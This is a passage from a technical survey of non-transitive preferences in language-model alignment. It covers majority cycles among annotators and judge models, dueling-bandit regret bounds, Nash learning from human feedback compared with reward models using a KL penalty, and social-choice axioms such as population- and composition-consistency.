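The cycles also disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions. The twenty models form 1,140 groups of three, and none was a cycle in GPT-4-Turbo's average preferences. Some win rates still differed from what a Bradley–Terry model would predict. For example, GPT-4-Turbo's responses tied with GPT-4o's, which beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo's responses should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but they won 72% of the time.

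### When repetition does not remove the inconsistency

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ran the most thorough test for noise. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs, and each model saw every pair several times in each order under each of four wordings.

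For each model and task, researchers measured how far the preferences violated strong stochastic transitivity. They also simulated the violations that noise would cause if the choices came from a single utility function. The actual violations were larger in nearly all cases. The preferences remained significantly non-transitive for every model and task even when the wording and order were fixed.

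Only some of these violations are cycles, because strong transitivity can fail even when the options can still be ranked consistently. In one cycle, from the moral dilemmas where the model had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model contains several consistent orderings and uses one of them for each answer. A single model would then behave like the group of three voters. To test this, they fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models and calculated an effective number of orderings, which gives less weight to rarely used ones. This number ranged from 1 to 4.9 across models and tasks, and was 2.6 for human answers to the moral dilemmas.

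The mixture often predicts choices better than a single utility, but it probably doesn't explain all of the inconsistency. It needed only one ordering to describe Gemma 3 12B's preferences on jokes, populations and half-lives, yet those preferences still failed the transitivity test. It needed almost five orderings for OLMo 3 7B on city populations, which have only one correct order. The extra orderings are more likely to reflect patterns of error than different values.

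### How likely cycles are in theory

Liu and colleagues ask how often cycles should occur if every annotator has a consistent ranking. They first show that it is enough to look for cycles of three. Suppose a longer cycle has A beating B and B beating C. If C beats A, these three form a cycle. If A beats C, removing B leaves a shorter cycle. Repeating this step always ends with a cycle of three.

Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and a large group's preferences depend on what share of annotators holds each ranking. Liu and colleagues sampled these shares at random and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. If just three annotators each pick a ranking at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6%.

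If the annotators' rankings are random, a cycle quickly becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. A hundred responses can be split into 33 separate groups of three. Each group has an independent 5.6% chance of forming a cycle, so the probability that at least one does is 85%. With 300 responses, it exceeds 99%. Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more annotators, the probability of having no cycle shrinks exponentially as responses are added.

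The Condorcet winner disappears more slowly. For n responses and m annotators, Liu and colleagues show that the probability that one exists shrinks like

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three annotators this is 1/√n, and with an even number it is 1/n. For three annotators with random rankings, a direct calculation gives these approximate probabilities:

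| Responses | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a Condorcet winner** | 94% | 68% | 26% | 9% | 3% |

Under the same assumption of random rankings, *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture* (2026) proves that as the number of options grows, a majority cycle through all of them becomes almost certain. The top cycle then contains every option, including bad ones.

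Liu and colleagues also allow some responses to be better than others. In the Luce model, each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. The exponential result for cycles and the rate for Condorcet winners still hold if the weights stay between two fixed positive limits. If somewhat less than half of the annotators have arbitrary rankings, the chance of a Condorcet winner still tends to zero, but the proven bound shrinks more slowly.

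For three annotators and equal weights, the proven upper bound on the chance of a Condorcet winner falls below 1 only at around 10³⁰ responses. But simulations with 100 to 400 responses closely followed the predicted rate. In those simulations, one response had up to 1.65 times the weight of the others.

### Whether annotators behave like this

The Luce model weakens the case against reward models. In this model, an annotator prefers response a to response b with probability λ(a)/(λ(a) + λ(b)), where λ(a) and λ(b) are the responses' weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the logarithm of the weight as the utility, so a reward model can represent the population's preferences perfectly. The cycles appear only because a small panel is a noisy sample of that population.

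For example, if a has twice the weight of b, two thirds of the population prefers a. Most of a panel of three will prefer b 26% of the time, but most of a panel of 101 will do so less than 0.1% of the time. If the number of responses is fixed and their weights all differ, every cycle eventually disappears as annotators are added. The theorems instead fix the number of annotators and let the number of responses grow.

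Liu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that developers have a limited number of annotators, while a model can write endlessly many responses. This describes the data fairly, but a developer usually wants to serve all users, not just the few who judged a given prompt. Cycles survive in a large population only if disagreement is organized, as when three equal groups hold the three voters' rankings, and the Luce model leaves out this kind of disagreement.

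The limits on the weights also matter because they guarantee that every new response has a real chance of being ranked above the best one, however many there already are. If one response instead had nine times the combined weight of all the others, each annotator would rank it first with probability 0.9. At least two of three annotators would do so with probability 97%, making it the Condorcet winner no matter how many other responses exist.

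Even a prompt with one correct answer may lack a Condorcet winner, because a model can phrase that answer in thousands of ways. Annotators may have no firm preference among the phrasings, so none reliably beats all the others. The lack of a winner is harmless here, since any of the good phrasings would do. Assuming that every annotator strictly ranks all responses hides this, because it treats indifference as a preference.

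### Few options and many

Majority cycles are rare in elections, although Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard that reports one in real data. Elections usually have few candidates and many voters, the reverse of the situation in the theorems. Voters' preferences also have a common structure. If candidates lie on a line from left to right and each voter prefers candidates closer to their own position, the middle voter's favorite beats every other candidate. Responses to a prompt may vary along such a line, for example from short to long, but they also differ in accuracy, tone and much else. When several of these matter, a single winner is no longer guaranteed.

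It is still reasonable to assume that a handful of responses has a Condorcet winner. Three options without ties lack a Condorcet winner only if they form a cycle, and GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were transitive for more than 91% of instructions in every group that Xu and colleagues tested. The assumption also seems safe for a short list of models compared over many prompts. It is much less safe with a weak judge or only one comparison per pair.

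The search data and the theory both suggest that large sets will often lack a Condorcet winner. They differ on how many options remain in contention. The search data suggest at most five, whereas random rankings put every option in the top cycle. Nobody has measured this for the full range of responses a language model can produce.

The size of the margins matters as much as the number of cycles. If no margin among the top responses exceeds 0.02, whichever one a developer picks loses at most 52% of its duels against any other, so a lottery would improve the worst case by at most two percentage points. In the five-option table, each of the three options in the cycle loses to another by at least 0.25, and the lottery improves the worst case by at least 25 points. Most inconsistencies among judge models involve close pairs, which suggests small margins, but the Arena and search studies do not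 report the margins within their cycles.

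## What learning without a utility costs

A defender of utilities can accept that real preferences contain cycles and still object to the number of duels needed to model them. Without a utility, a learner may have to estimate every pair of options separately. If cycles are rare and their margins small, modelling them may not be worth the extra duels.

The regret bounds from the earlier sections give a first idea of what is lost by learning without a utility. In this table, d is the number of features or dimensions, and F is a set of candidate preference functions.

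| Assumption | Standard of "best" | Algorithm | Growth with T | Growth with K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility with a linear link | Highest utility | MultiSBM | log T | K |
| Bradley–Terry utility, linear in d features | Highest utility | GINOP | √T | None (d instead) |
| Concave utility in d dimensions | Highest utility | Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent | T^(3/4) | None (√d instead) |
| Complete ranking, strong transitivity, triangle inequality | Condorcet winner | Interleaved Filter | log T | K |
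| A Condorcet winner exists | Condorcet winner | RMED | log T | K |
| No exact ties | Copeland winner | CCB | log T | K, plus K² once |
| None | Borda winner | Dueling-EXP3 | T^(2/3) | K^(1/3) |
| None | Von Neumann winner | Sparring | √T | √K |
| The true preference function is in F | Von Neumann winner | MinMaxDB | √T | √K, times the root of the logarithm of F's size |

The table omits constants, logarithms of K, and the margins or utility gaps that every log T bound contains. It also treats the number of Copeland winners and the number of their defeats as fixed.

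Regret does not always grow faster under weaker assumptions. Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent assumes a utility and has the fastest-growing regret in the table, though it searches an infinite space. Sparring assumes nothing, and its regret grows with T at the same rate as GINOP's.

### Each regret measures a different shortfall

A low rate in one row can go with a very high regret by the standard of another row. In the five-option table, suppose that one learner always plays option 4 against itself and another draws both options from the von Neumann winner. Their average regret per round depends on the standard:

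| | Copeland regret | Borda regret | Margin of the strongest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always option 4** | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Von Neumann winner** | 0.25 | 0.035 | 0 |

Over a million rounds, the first learner has no Copeland regret, but an opponent that always plays option 1 would gain a total margin of 250,000 over it. The second learner has a Copeland regret of 250,000. Comparing log T with √T does not show these differences.

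How regret is measured can also change its rate under a single model of preferences. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2026 result on online RLHF that avoids the saturation constant. For that result, Chen and colleagues measured regret by win rates against a fixed policy instead of lost utility.

Two bounds for the same standard can still be hard to compare. Interleaved Filter's bound depends only on the winner's smallest margin, while RUCB's combines all of the winner's margins, so Busa-Fekete and colleagues do not consider the two directly comparable. Some bounds also limit average regret, while others hold only with high probability and don't limit regret in the remaining cases.

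### When a log T bound exceeds a √T bound

Suppose one of ten options beats each of the other nine by the same margin Δ, and the nine are evenly matched. Strong transitivity then holds, so Sparring's regret and a Condorcet learner's strong regret measure the same thing. Ignoring constants, the Condorcet bound is (K/Δ) · ln T and Sparring's is √(KT).

| Rounds | Condorcet bound, Δ = 0.05 | Condorcet bound, Δ = 0.005 | Sparring bound |
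|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,840 | 18,400 | 320 |
| 1 million | 2,760 | 27,600 | 3,160 |
| 100 million | 3,680 | 36,800 | 31,600 |
| 1 billion | 4,140 | 41,400 | 100,000 |

With a margin of 0.05, the logarithmic bound is the higher of the two until about 730,000 rounds. With a margin of 0.005, it stays higher until about 140 million. A small margin makes the winner hard to find, but it also means that each mistake adds little regret. At a margin of 0.005, even a learner that learned nothing would have a regret of at most 5,000 after a million rounds, so the logarithmic bound of 27,600 is useless.

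Regret is at most Δ · T and, up to constants, at most (K/Δ) · ln T. For a million rounds, these two limits meet at a margin of about 0.012, where both are about 11,800. This value is √(KT · ln T), so a logarithmic bound that has to cover every possible margin grows roughly as √T. Saha and Krishnamurthy point out that worst-case regret is at least of order √T even if a Condorcet winner exists. Much of the difference between log T and √T in the table therefore arises because a log T bound describes one fixed matrix, while a √T bound covers all matrices at once.

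### The cost of having many options

The effect of weaker assumptions is easier to see when the algorithm and the measure of regret stay the same. Chen and Frazier's Winner Stays algorithm (2017) keeps the winner of each match and compares it with the next opponent. Busa-Fekete and colleagues report that its expected weak regret does not grow with T. It is of order K log K if the options have a complete ranking, and of order K² if there is only a Condorcet winner. For 100 options, that is about 460 compared with 10,000, ignoring constants.

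For strong regret, a variant of the algorithm has bounds of order K log K + K log T with a ranking and K² + K log T without one. The difference between the two bounds does not grow with T. This agrees with Komiyama and colleagues' lower bound, in which the part that grows with log T is the same with or without a ranking.

The number of duels a learner needs can depend as much on its goal as on its assumptions. Falahatgar and colleagues showed in 2017 that, under strong stochastic transitivity, a learner choosing among K options can find one that no other beats by more than a small tolerance with order K duels. Ranking all the options under the same assumption takes order K² duels, and for 1,000 options K² is a thousand times K. With no assumptions, a learner can find an approximate Borda winner with order K duels, but SAVAGE needs order K² in general to find a Copeland winner.

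### Learning a preference function

A utility saves duels because it generalizes from some pairs to others. A preference function can generalize too, if it predicts p(a,b) from features of the context and the two options. Saha and Krishnamurthy measure how well such a learner does by its best-response regret:

Σ over t of max over c of E[(m(c,a) + m(c,b))/2].

Here m is the margin in the context of round t, c is any option, and the expectation E is over the learner's random choice of a and b. Saha and Krishnamurthy use twice this amount. The opponent may pick a new c in every round and knows the learner's probabilities, but not which a and b the learner draws.

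The definition of regret has to take the expectation before the maximum, because otherwise the opponent could choose its option after seeing the two that the learner drew. In the three-voter cycle, such an opponent could always choose an option with an average margin of at least 1/12 over those two. Every learner's regret would then grow in proportion to T, even if the learner knew the preference matrix perfectly.

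Their algorithm, MinMaxDB, repeats three steps:

1. Predict the margin of every pair in the current context with a regression method.
2. Find a lottery w in which every option i satisfies: (i's predicted margin over the lottery) + 1/(γ · w(i)) ≤ 5K/(2γ).
3. Draw both options from the lottery, let them duel, and give the result to the regression method.

The condition in step 2 keeps any option from having a large predicted margin over the lottery and forces some exploration. With ten options and γ = 1,000, an option predicted to tie with the lottery must have a probability of at least 4%, while one predicted to lose by 0.2 needs only 0.44%. Longer runs use a larger γ, so the learner spends a smaller share of its rounds on options that look poor.

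In each round, the regret is at most a multiple of the expected squared prediction error plus a term of order K/γ. If the lottery is easy to exploit, its duels are likely to expose a prediction error, which the regression method then corrects. Adding up the rounds gives a total regret bound of √(K · T · log|F|), where |F| is the number of candidate functions.

The bound thus depends on the complexity of the preference function, but it still includes a factor of √K. For margins that are linear in d features of a pair, MinMaxDB's regret is of order √(dKT), up to logarithms. Saha and Krishnamurthy also adapt a method from research on multi-step games that removes K in the linear case and has regret of order d√T, the same order as GINOP's leading term.

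However, the number of features need not be the same. With ten features per option, a linear utility has ten weights. A preference function that multiplies each feature of one option by each feature of the other, and reverses its sign when the options are swapped, has 45 weights. By these bounds, being able to represent cycles would multiply the regret by about 4.5, however many rounds the learner plays. The comparison is rough because GINOP's regret is measured in utility and best-response regret is measured in margins.

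All of this assumes that the true function is among the candidates. Without that assumption, the known methods for ordinary contextual bandits do not extend to duels, because they accurately estimate every policy's regret, and doing so with duels itself causes large regret.

### How much of the response space the data must cover

A language model has 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses, so a bound that contains √K is useless for it, and MinMaxDB could not list its predictions. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds without K for the same regularized game as in NLHF. Unlike Munos and colleagues' bound for Nash-MD, these bounds are stated in terms of the number of comparisons. A policy's error is how far its value in the regularized game falls below 1/2 against the strongest opposing policy.

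Their offline method uses a fixed set of n comparisons. It first finds the preference function that fits them best and keeps every other candidate that makes similar predictions on the same data. It then scores each policy by its result against the worst combination of an opponent and a remaining candidate, and picks the policy with the highest score. This caution protects against responses whose win probabilities the fitted function happens to overestimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

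4 · √(2 · C · ln(|F|/δ) / n).

The coverage coefficient C compares the prediction error on duels between the equilibrium policy and any possible opponent with the prediction error on the pairs in the data. C is small if candidate functions that agree on the data also agree on those duels. With 10³⁰ candidate functions and δ = 0.05, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 230,000 × C comparisons.

A utility reduces the amount of data needed, because a Bradley–Terry model can infer how often A beats C from how often each beats B. A general preference model may have no basis for a prediction until it has been trained on similar pairs. The data therefore has to cover pairs of the equilibrium policy's responses and whatever an opponent might produce.

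Ye and colleagues doubt that a fixed dataset can do this for language models. They cite an RLHF run in which the trained model made its responses, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as likely as the original model did. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the 7-billion and 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma model on 15,000 prompts. They conclude that the coverage coefficient probably becomes enormous.

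These figures are indirect evidence about C. They measure how differently two models spread their probability over whole responses, while C depends on how well a preference function generalizes, so C could be far smaller. A reward model trained on the same comparisons would also have to score responses unlike those in its data, so the figures support collecting new comparisons during training more than they support assuming a utility.

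### Collecting comparisons during training

The online method of Ye and colleagues works in batches and uses two policies. The main policy is the equilibrium for the preference function that best fits the data so far. The second, called the enhancer, produces responses for which the outcome of a comparison with the main policy's responses is as uncertain as possible. Annotators compare responses from the two, and the learner refits the preference function before the next batch.

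Coverage now matters less, because the learner can seek out the comparisons it lacks. The bound depends instead on the eluder coefficient, which limits how often new duels can still surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. The number of batches T must be at least twice this coefficient, and each batch needs

18 · T · ln(2T|F|/δ) / ε²

comparisons for an error of ε. If the coefficient is 10, with the other numbers as before, this means 20 batches of about 2.7 million comparisons, or 55 million in total. The online bound is therefore lower than the offline one only if C exceeds about 240. It also guarantees only that one of the 20 main policies is good enough, so the developer needs further comparisons to find out which.

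Both numbers are impractically large, as worst-case bounds usually are, but the bounds are more useful for seeing why learning without a utility requires more data. If F contains only functions that come from a linear utility, the uncertainty that guides the enhancer reduces to that of a reward model, up to a saturation constant. Dropping the utility increases the data required because F becomes larger and new duels can differ from what past duels predict in more ways.

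### Logarithmic regret with a KL penalty

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) improves the rate without using the enhancer. The learner samples from the equilibrium policy for its current estimate. With general preferences and a KL penalty, its regret is of order log T, whereas the paper credits Ye and colleagues with a rate of √T. In the offline setting, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 then takes ten times as many comparisons instead of a hundred.

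One reason is that the penalty alone makes the policy explore. The equilibrium policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(p(y,π*)/τ). Because the win probability p(y,π*) lies between 0 and 1, the probability of any response can differ from its probability under the reference policy by a factor of at most e^(1/τ). This bound holds for every preference function, so however wrong its current estimate is, the learner keeps sampling every response that the reference policy produces, and its data always covers the equilibrium to some extent.

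That factor is 2.7 for τ = 1, about 22,000 for τ = 0.1, and about 10⁴³ for τ = 0.01. With a weak penalty, the guarantee can therefore be of little practical use, even though the rate is still logarithmic.

The penalty also makes small errors less harmful. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes the regularized game as strictly concave in the first player's policy and strictly convex in the second's, and identifies its single solution as a quantal response equilibrium. Near that solution, a small change in either player's policy changes the objective very little.

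For example, suppose that B beats A by a margin of 0.05, but the learner estimates that A beats B by 0.05. Without a penalty, it always produces A and falls short by 0.05. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, it produces A 62% of the time, when 38% would be right, and falls short by only 0.012. If the true margin and the estimate are both half as large, the shortfall without a penalty is halved, to 0.025. With the penalty, the shortfall drops to about a quarter of its earlier value, 0.003.

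Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√t after t rounds. If the shortfall in each round is proportional to the error, the total over T rounds grows like √T. If it is proportional to the square of the error, it shrinks like 1/t, and the total grows like log T.

This is consistent with the lower bound of order √T, which applies to the game without a penalty. Logarithmic regret here means only that the learner quickly approaches the regularized equilibrium, which is not exactly a von Neumann winner. A smaller τ brings the two closer but weakens both effects of the penalty.

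*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* obtains the same orders, log T and 1/ε, for the Bradley–Terry model. With the KL penalty that developers normally use, these bounds therefore grow with T at the same rate with or without a utility. This is the strongest theoretical reply to the argument that learning without a utility is less efficient, although the constants can still differ. In the paper's experiments, greedy sampling performed about as well as earlier methods with more elaborate exploration, whether or not the preferences came from a utility.

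Later papers follow the same approach. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) presents BENPO, an algorithm that assumes no utility and also solves the regularized game for its current estimate in every round. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) treats both general and Bradley–Terry preferences, and aims to remove the eluder dimension, a close relative of the eluder coefficient, from the bounds.

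### Reward models and preference models on the same data

Ye and colleagues also ran a more direct test of what is lost by learning without a utility. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same starting network on the same comparisons, then tested both on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model judged correctly.

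| Starting network | Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Reward | 95.0 | 40.8 | 81.2 | 74.2 |
| Gemma 2B | Preference | 96.0 | 40.5 | 82.8 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Reward | 99.4 | 65.0 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Preference | 98.9 | 65.2 | 89.5 | 94.8 |

The general preference model did about as well as the reward model in most categories and 6.5 to 7 points better in reasoning, even though Ye and colleagues had tuned the data mix and training settings mainly for the reward model. If it needed much more data, it should have done worse here. Because the training data contained little mathematics or code, Ye and colleagues suggest that the preference model may also generalize better.

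The gain may have little to do with cycles. The preference model takes both responses as input and picks one, while a reward model has to score each response separately. Comparing the responses directly could make it easier to detect an error in a calculation.

A preference model takes more computation to use than a reward model. Ranking 64 responses to a prompt takes 64 calls to a reward model, but comparing every pair takes 2,016 calls to a preference model. A knockout tournament needs only 63 comparisons, though it may pick a poor response if the preferences contain cycles.

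### Choosing which responses people compare

Bandit algorithms can also reduce the number of labels by choosing informative pairs. Double Thompson Sampling, which Wu and Liu introduced in 2016, keeps a probability distribution over possible preference matrices. As Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe it, the algorithm draws two independent sets of samples from this distribution, one for choosing each option in the duel. It uses confidence bounds to exclude options that are unlikely to win. The two chosen options tend to differ while the distribution is broad and to coincide once it has narrowed. The original algorithm looks for a Copeland winner and does not assume a utility function.

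Dwaracherla and colleagues adapted the method to language models in 2024, but their version uses a utility. It draws two plausible reward functions and obtains a comparison between the responses each ranks first. They reported that efficient exploration reached high performance with far fewer comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues cite four more papers from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that choosing comparisons adaptively can make better use of labels. The mechanism they study, saturation, arises in the Bradley–Terry model and so assumes a utility.

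Ye and colleagues assumed no utility in their online experiment. They started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, an openly available model, and trained it in three rounds on 60,000 prompts. Computing the most uncertain policy is impractical for a neural network, so they replaced the enhancer with a tournament that picked the best of four responses the current model wrote to each prompt. A preference model based on Llama 3 8B stood in for human annotators.

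That preference model chose the final online model's responses over those of a model trained offline with Identity Preference Optimization in 78% of comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 was both the judge and the opponent, the online model had a win rate of 17.7% and the offline model had 9.4%.

The experiment does not measure how many labels the method saves. The online model learned from fresh responses over several rounds, and each tournament of four used three extra judgments per prompt, so the improvement could come from the newer data, the additional judgments or the choice of pairs. A fair test would give every method the same number of judgments and compare the tournament winner with a randomly chosen second response.

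## Which winner should stand for people who disagree

If 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones, someone has to decide how much each group's wishes count, because collecting more data will not settle which answer is best. Voting theorists approach such questions by listing properties, called axioms, that a fair rule should have and working out which rules have them.

### Merging groups and adding variants

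Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that two axioms together single out the von Neumann winner.

Population-consistency requires that if two groups of voters would each choose a certain lottery, that lottery is also among the choices of the merged group. The von Neumann winner meets this requirement because the margins in the merged group are a weighted average of the margins in the two groups, so a lottery that loses to no option in either group also loses to none in the merged group.

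Composition-consistency concerns variants, which are options that every voter ranks next to each other, such as two phrasings of one answer. Unlike the exact copy in the earlier example, a variant may be preferred to another. The property requires that adding variants not change the probability of any other option, and that variants divide their joint probability as they would if they were the only options. In the earlier five-voter cycle, the lottery picked A with probability 0.6 and B and C with probability 0.2 each. If C comes in two phrasings and most voters prefer the first, that phrasing gets the whole 0.2.

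The theorem also has several background conditions:

- Every voter ranks all the options, and only the share of voters with each ranking matters.
- If there are two options and everyone prefers the same one, the rule picks it.
- The rule may accept several lotteries, but then it must also accept any mixture of them. An arbitrarily small change in the electorate must be enough to leave only one.
- If a series of electorates approaches a limit and their chosen lotteries do too, the rule must accept the limiting lottery for the limiting electorate.
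- The supply of possible options is infinite, although each vote involves finitely many.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem to electorates with a finite number of voters and shows that the theorem requires an infinite supply of options. With any finite supply of five or more, some other rule satisfies both axioms but occasionally selects lotteries that are only close to being von Neumann winners. Language models with a length limit have a finite supply of responses, so only this approximate version of the theorem applies to them.

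No rule without lotteries satisfies both axioms. Borda's rule is population-consistent but mishandles variants. Rules that always select the Condorcet winner can handle variants, but without lotteries they are not population-consistent. Brandl and colleagues therefore present the lottery as one way to resolve the eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

### The case for drawing a voter at random

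Random dictatorship is a different lottery, which draws one voter at random and selects that voter's first choice. It gives a 30% minority its favorite 30% of the time. It is population-consistent, and adding variants of one option does not affect the probability of the others. But it violates the requirement on how variants divide their combined probability.

Suppose half the voters rank A first, B second and B′ third, and the other half rank them in reverse. B and B′ are variants, and each would win half the time if they were the only options. Composition-consistency requires probabilities of 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and B′. Random dictatorship gives A and B′ 1/2 each, because nobody ranks B first.

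Anyone who thinks this outcome is fair has a reason to reject composition-consistency, and without that axiom they can accept the theorem and still reject the von Neumann winner. Brandl and colleagues can weaken the axiom to cover only the probabilities of the other options, but they then have to require that the rule choose a Condorcet winner when there is one, which already decides the question in favor of majorities.

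Random dictatorship is also the only rule that never lets voters gain by misreporting their preferences and never selects an option when everyone prefers the same alternative to it. With the von Neumann winner, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting, but not when there is a Condorcet winner.

Brandl and colleagues accept that choosing a president by lottery would be highly controversial. They consider lotteries more suitable for frequent decisions, such as where coworkers have lunch, because good and bad draws even out over time. A language model fits this description because it answers the same kind of prompt many times, but a user who asks an important question once gets only one draw.

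### Three groups and three responses

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash equilibrium can reflect the diversity of human preferences better than reward maximization. In their example, each of three groups has one firm preference and is indifferent between all other pairs.

| | Firm preference | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | Response 2 over response 1 | 1/3 − e |
| **Group 2** | Response 1 over response 3 | 1/3 + e/2 |
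| **Group 3** | Response 3 over response 2 | 1/3 + e/2 |

Response 2 wins all its duels with response 1 in group 1 and half of them in the other groups. Its margin is therefore half of group 1's share, or 1/6 − e/2. In the same way, response 1 beats response 3 and response 3 beats response 2, each by 1/6 + e/4. For small e, the three responses form a cycle.

Each response's equilibrium probability is again proportional to the margin between the other two, so responses 1 and 2 each have probability 1/3 + e/2 and response 3 has probability 1/3 − e.

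A reward model fitted to equally frequent pairs ranks the responses by their total margins, which are 3e/4 for response 1, −3e/4 for response 2 and zero for response 3. A policy that maximizes this reward always produces response 1 if e is positive and response 2 if e is negative. When e falls from 0.01 to −0.01, the policy therefore switches from always producing response 1 to always producing response 2, even though no group's share changes by more than two percentage points. Each equilibrium probability also changes by at most two points.

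The usual KL penalty removes most of this jump. At e = 0.01, the fitted rewards are about 0.01, −0.01 and 0. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, RLHF produces the three responses about 37%, 30% and 33% of the time.

The equilibrium changes smoothly, but its probabilities need not match the share of people who favor each response, because they are chosen to make the lottery hard to beat. At e = 0.1, group 1 makes up 23% of the population and the other two groups 38% each. Response 2, which only group 1 favors, has a probability of 38%, while response 3, which the larger group 3 favors, has only 23%.

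### A majority of 50.1%

If there are only two responses and 50.1% of people prefer A to B, A is the Condorcet winner. The von Neumann winner is then always A rather than a lottery, and reward maximization also always produces A, so the other 49.9% of people never get the response they prefer.

B gets a share only when the developer adds a KL penalty. Take a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.01. In NLHF, the equilibrium probability of each response is proportional to e^(p(y,π*)/τ), so

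log(π*(A)/π*(B)) = (p(A,π*) − p(B,π*))/τ.

Against A, response A wins 50% of duels and B wins 49.9%. Against B, A wins 50.1% and B wins 50%. A's advantage is 0.001 in both cases, so the right-hand side is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. The probability of A is σ(0.1), or about 52.5%.

In RLHF, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is log(0.501/0.499), or about 0.004. Dividing by τ gives 0.4, so the policy produces A with probability σ(0.4), or about 60%.

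When preferences are close to even, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is about four times the margin, so the same τ is a weaker penalty in RLHF than in NLHF. With τ = 0.04, RLHF would also produce A 52.5% of the time, so comparing them at the same τ does not show that NLHF is inherently gentler.

The penalty pulls the policy toward the reference policy, regardless of what people prefer. If the reference policy produces B 1% of the time, NLHF with τ = 0.01 produces it about 0.9% of the time, even though almost half the population prefers it. The penalty also barely protects the minority when the majority is larger. With a uniform reference policy and a 70% majority for A, NLHF with the same τ produces B about once in 500 million responses.

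### Changing the payoff of the game

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask whether a different payoff could handle disagreement better. They replace the win probability p in the game with a function Ψ(p), leave out the KL penalty and assume that no pair is exactly tied.

The game selects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists if and only if Ψ(p) is at least Ψ(1/2) for every p above 1/2 and less than Ψ(1/2) for every p below it. The size of each majority doesn't matter, so an inaccurate preference model can still lead to the Condorcet winner if it gets the majority right in every pair. In the two-response example, however, an error of 0.2 percentage points is enough to reverse the majority.

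When no Condorcet winner exists, a weaker requirement is that the policy produce only responses from the top cycle. Voting theorists call this Smith consistency. For a continuous Ψ, it requires the second part of the condition above and

Ψ(p) + Ψ(1 − p) = 2Ψ(1/2),

so that one player's gain matches the other's loss. Liu and colleagues had already shown that ordinary NLHF, with Ψ(p) = p, has this property. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), also meet the condition. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, a game with this payoff has the same objective as RLHF without a penalty.

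None of these payoffs gives minorities a proportional share. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth, learnable Ψ can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a target policy reflecting the full diversity of preferences, even if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. If people split 70–30 between two responses, a policy that matches that split cannot always select the majority's choice.

A reward model with a KL penalty can reproduce such a split. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the odds of producing A instead of B are e^(r(A) − r(B)), the same as the odds that a person prefers A. If 70% of people prefer A, the policy then produces A 70% of the time. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) mentions another approach to proportional alignment, proposed by Kim and colleagues.

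### Mild majorities and strong minorities

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, defend majority rule with an example about favorite colors. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. Three rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue beats each of the other colors by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. Red is the Borda winner, with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2.

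They trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from this population. RLHF produced red almost every time, and SPO, the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues, produced blue. After they removed green from the options, RLHF switched to blue and SPO's answers stayed the same. When the preferences formed a cycle, SPO produced each color about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on green. These results match the theory, but the experiment assumed that the majority's choice was the right one.

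Maura-Rivero and colleagues also say the lottery satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that a third option should not affect the choice between two others. It does so only in a weaker, probabilistic sense. Suppose three voters' preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The lottery then picks A and B equally often. If C drops out, it always picks A, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

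The color example can also support the Borda rule, because blue's opponents rank it last, while nobody ranks red below second. Suppose each person's first choice is worth 1 to them, their second 0.5 and their third 0. Red then has an average utility of 0.7, compared with 0.6 for blue. But if blue's three supporters value red at only 0.1, red's average falls to 0.46, below blue's. The rankings are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine which color has the higher average utility.

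### How much average utility a method can lose

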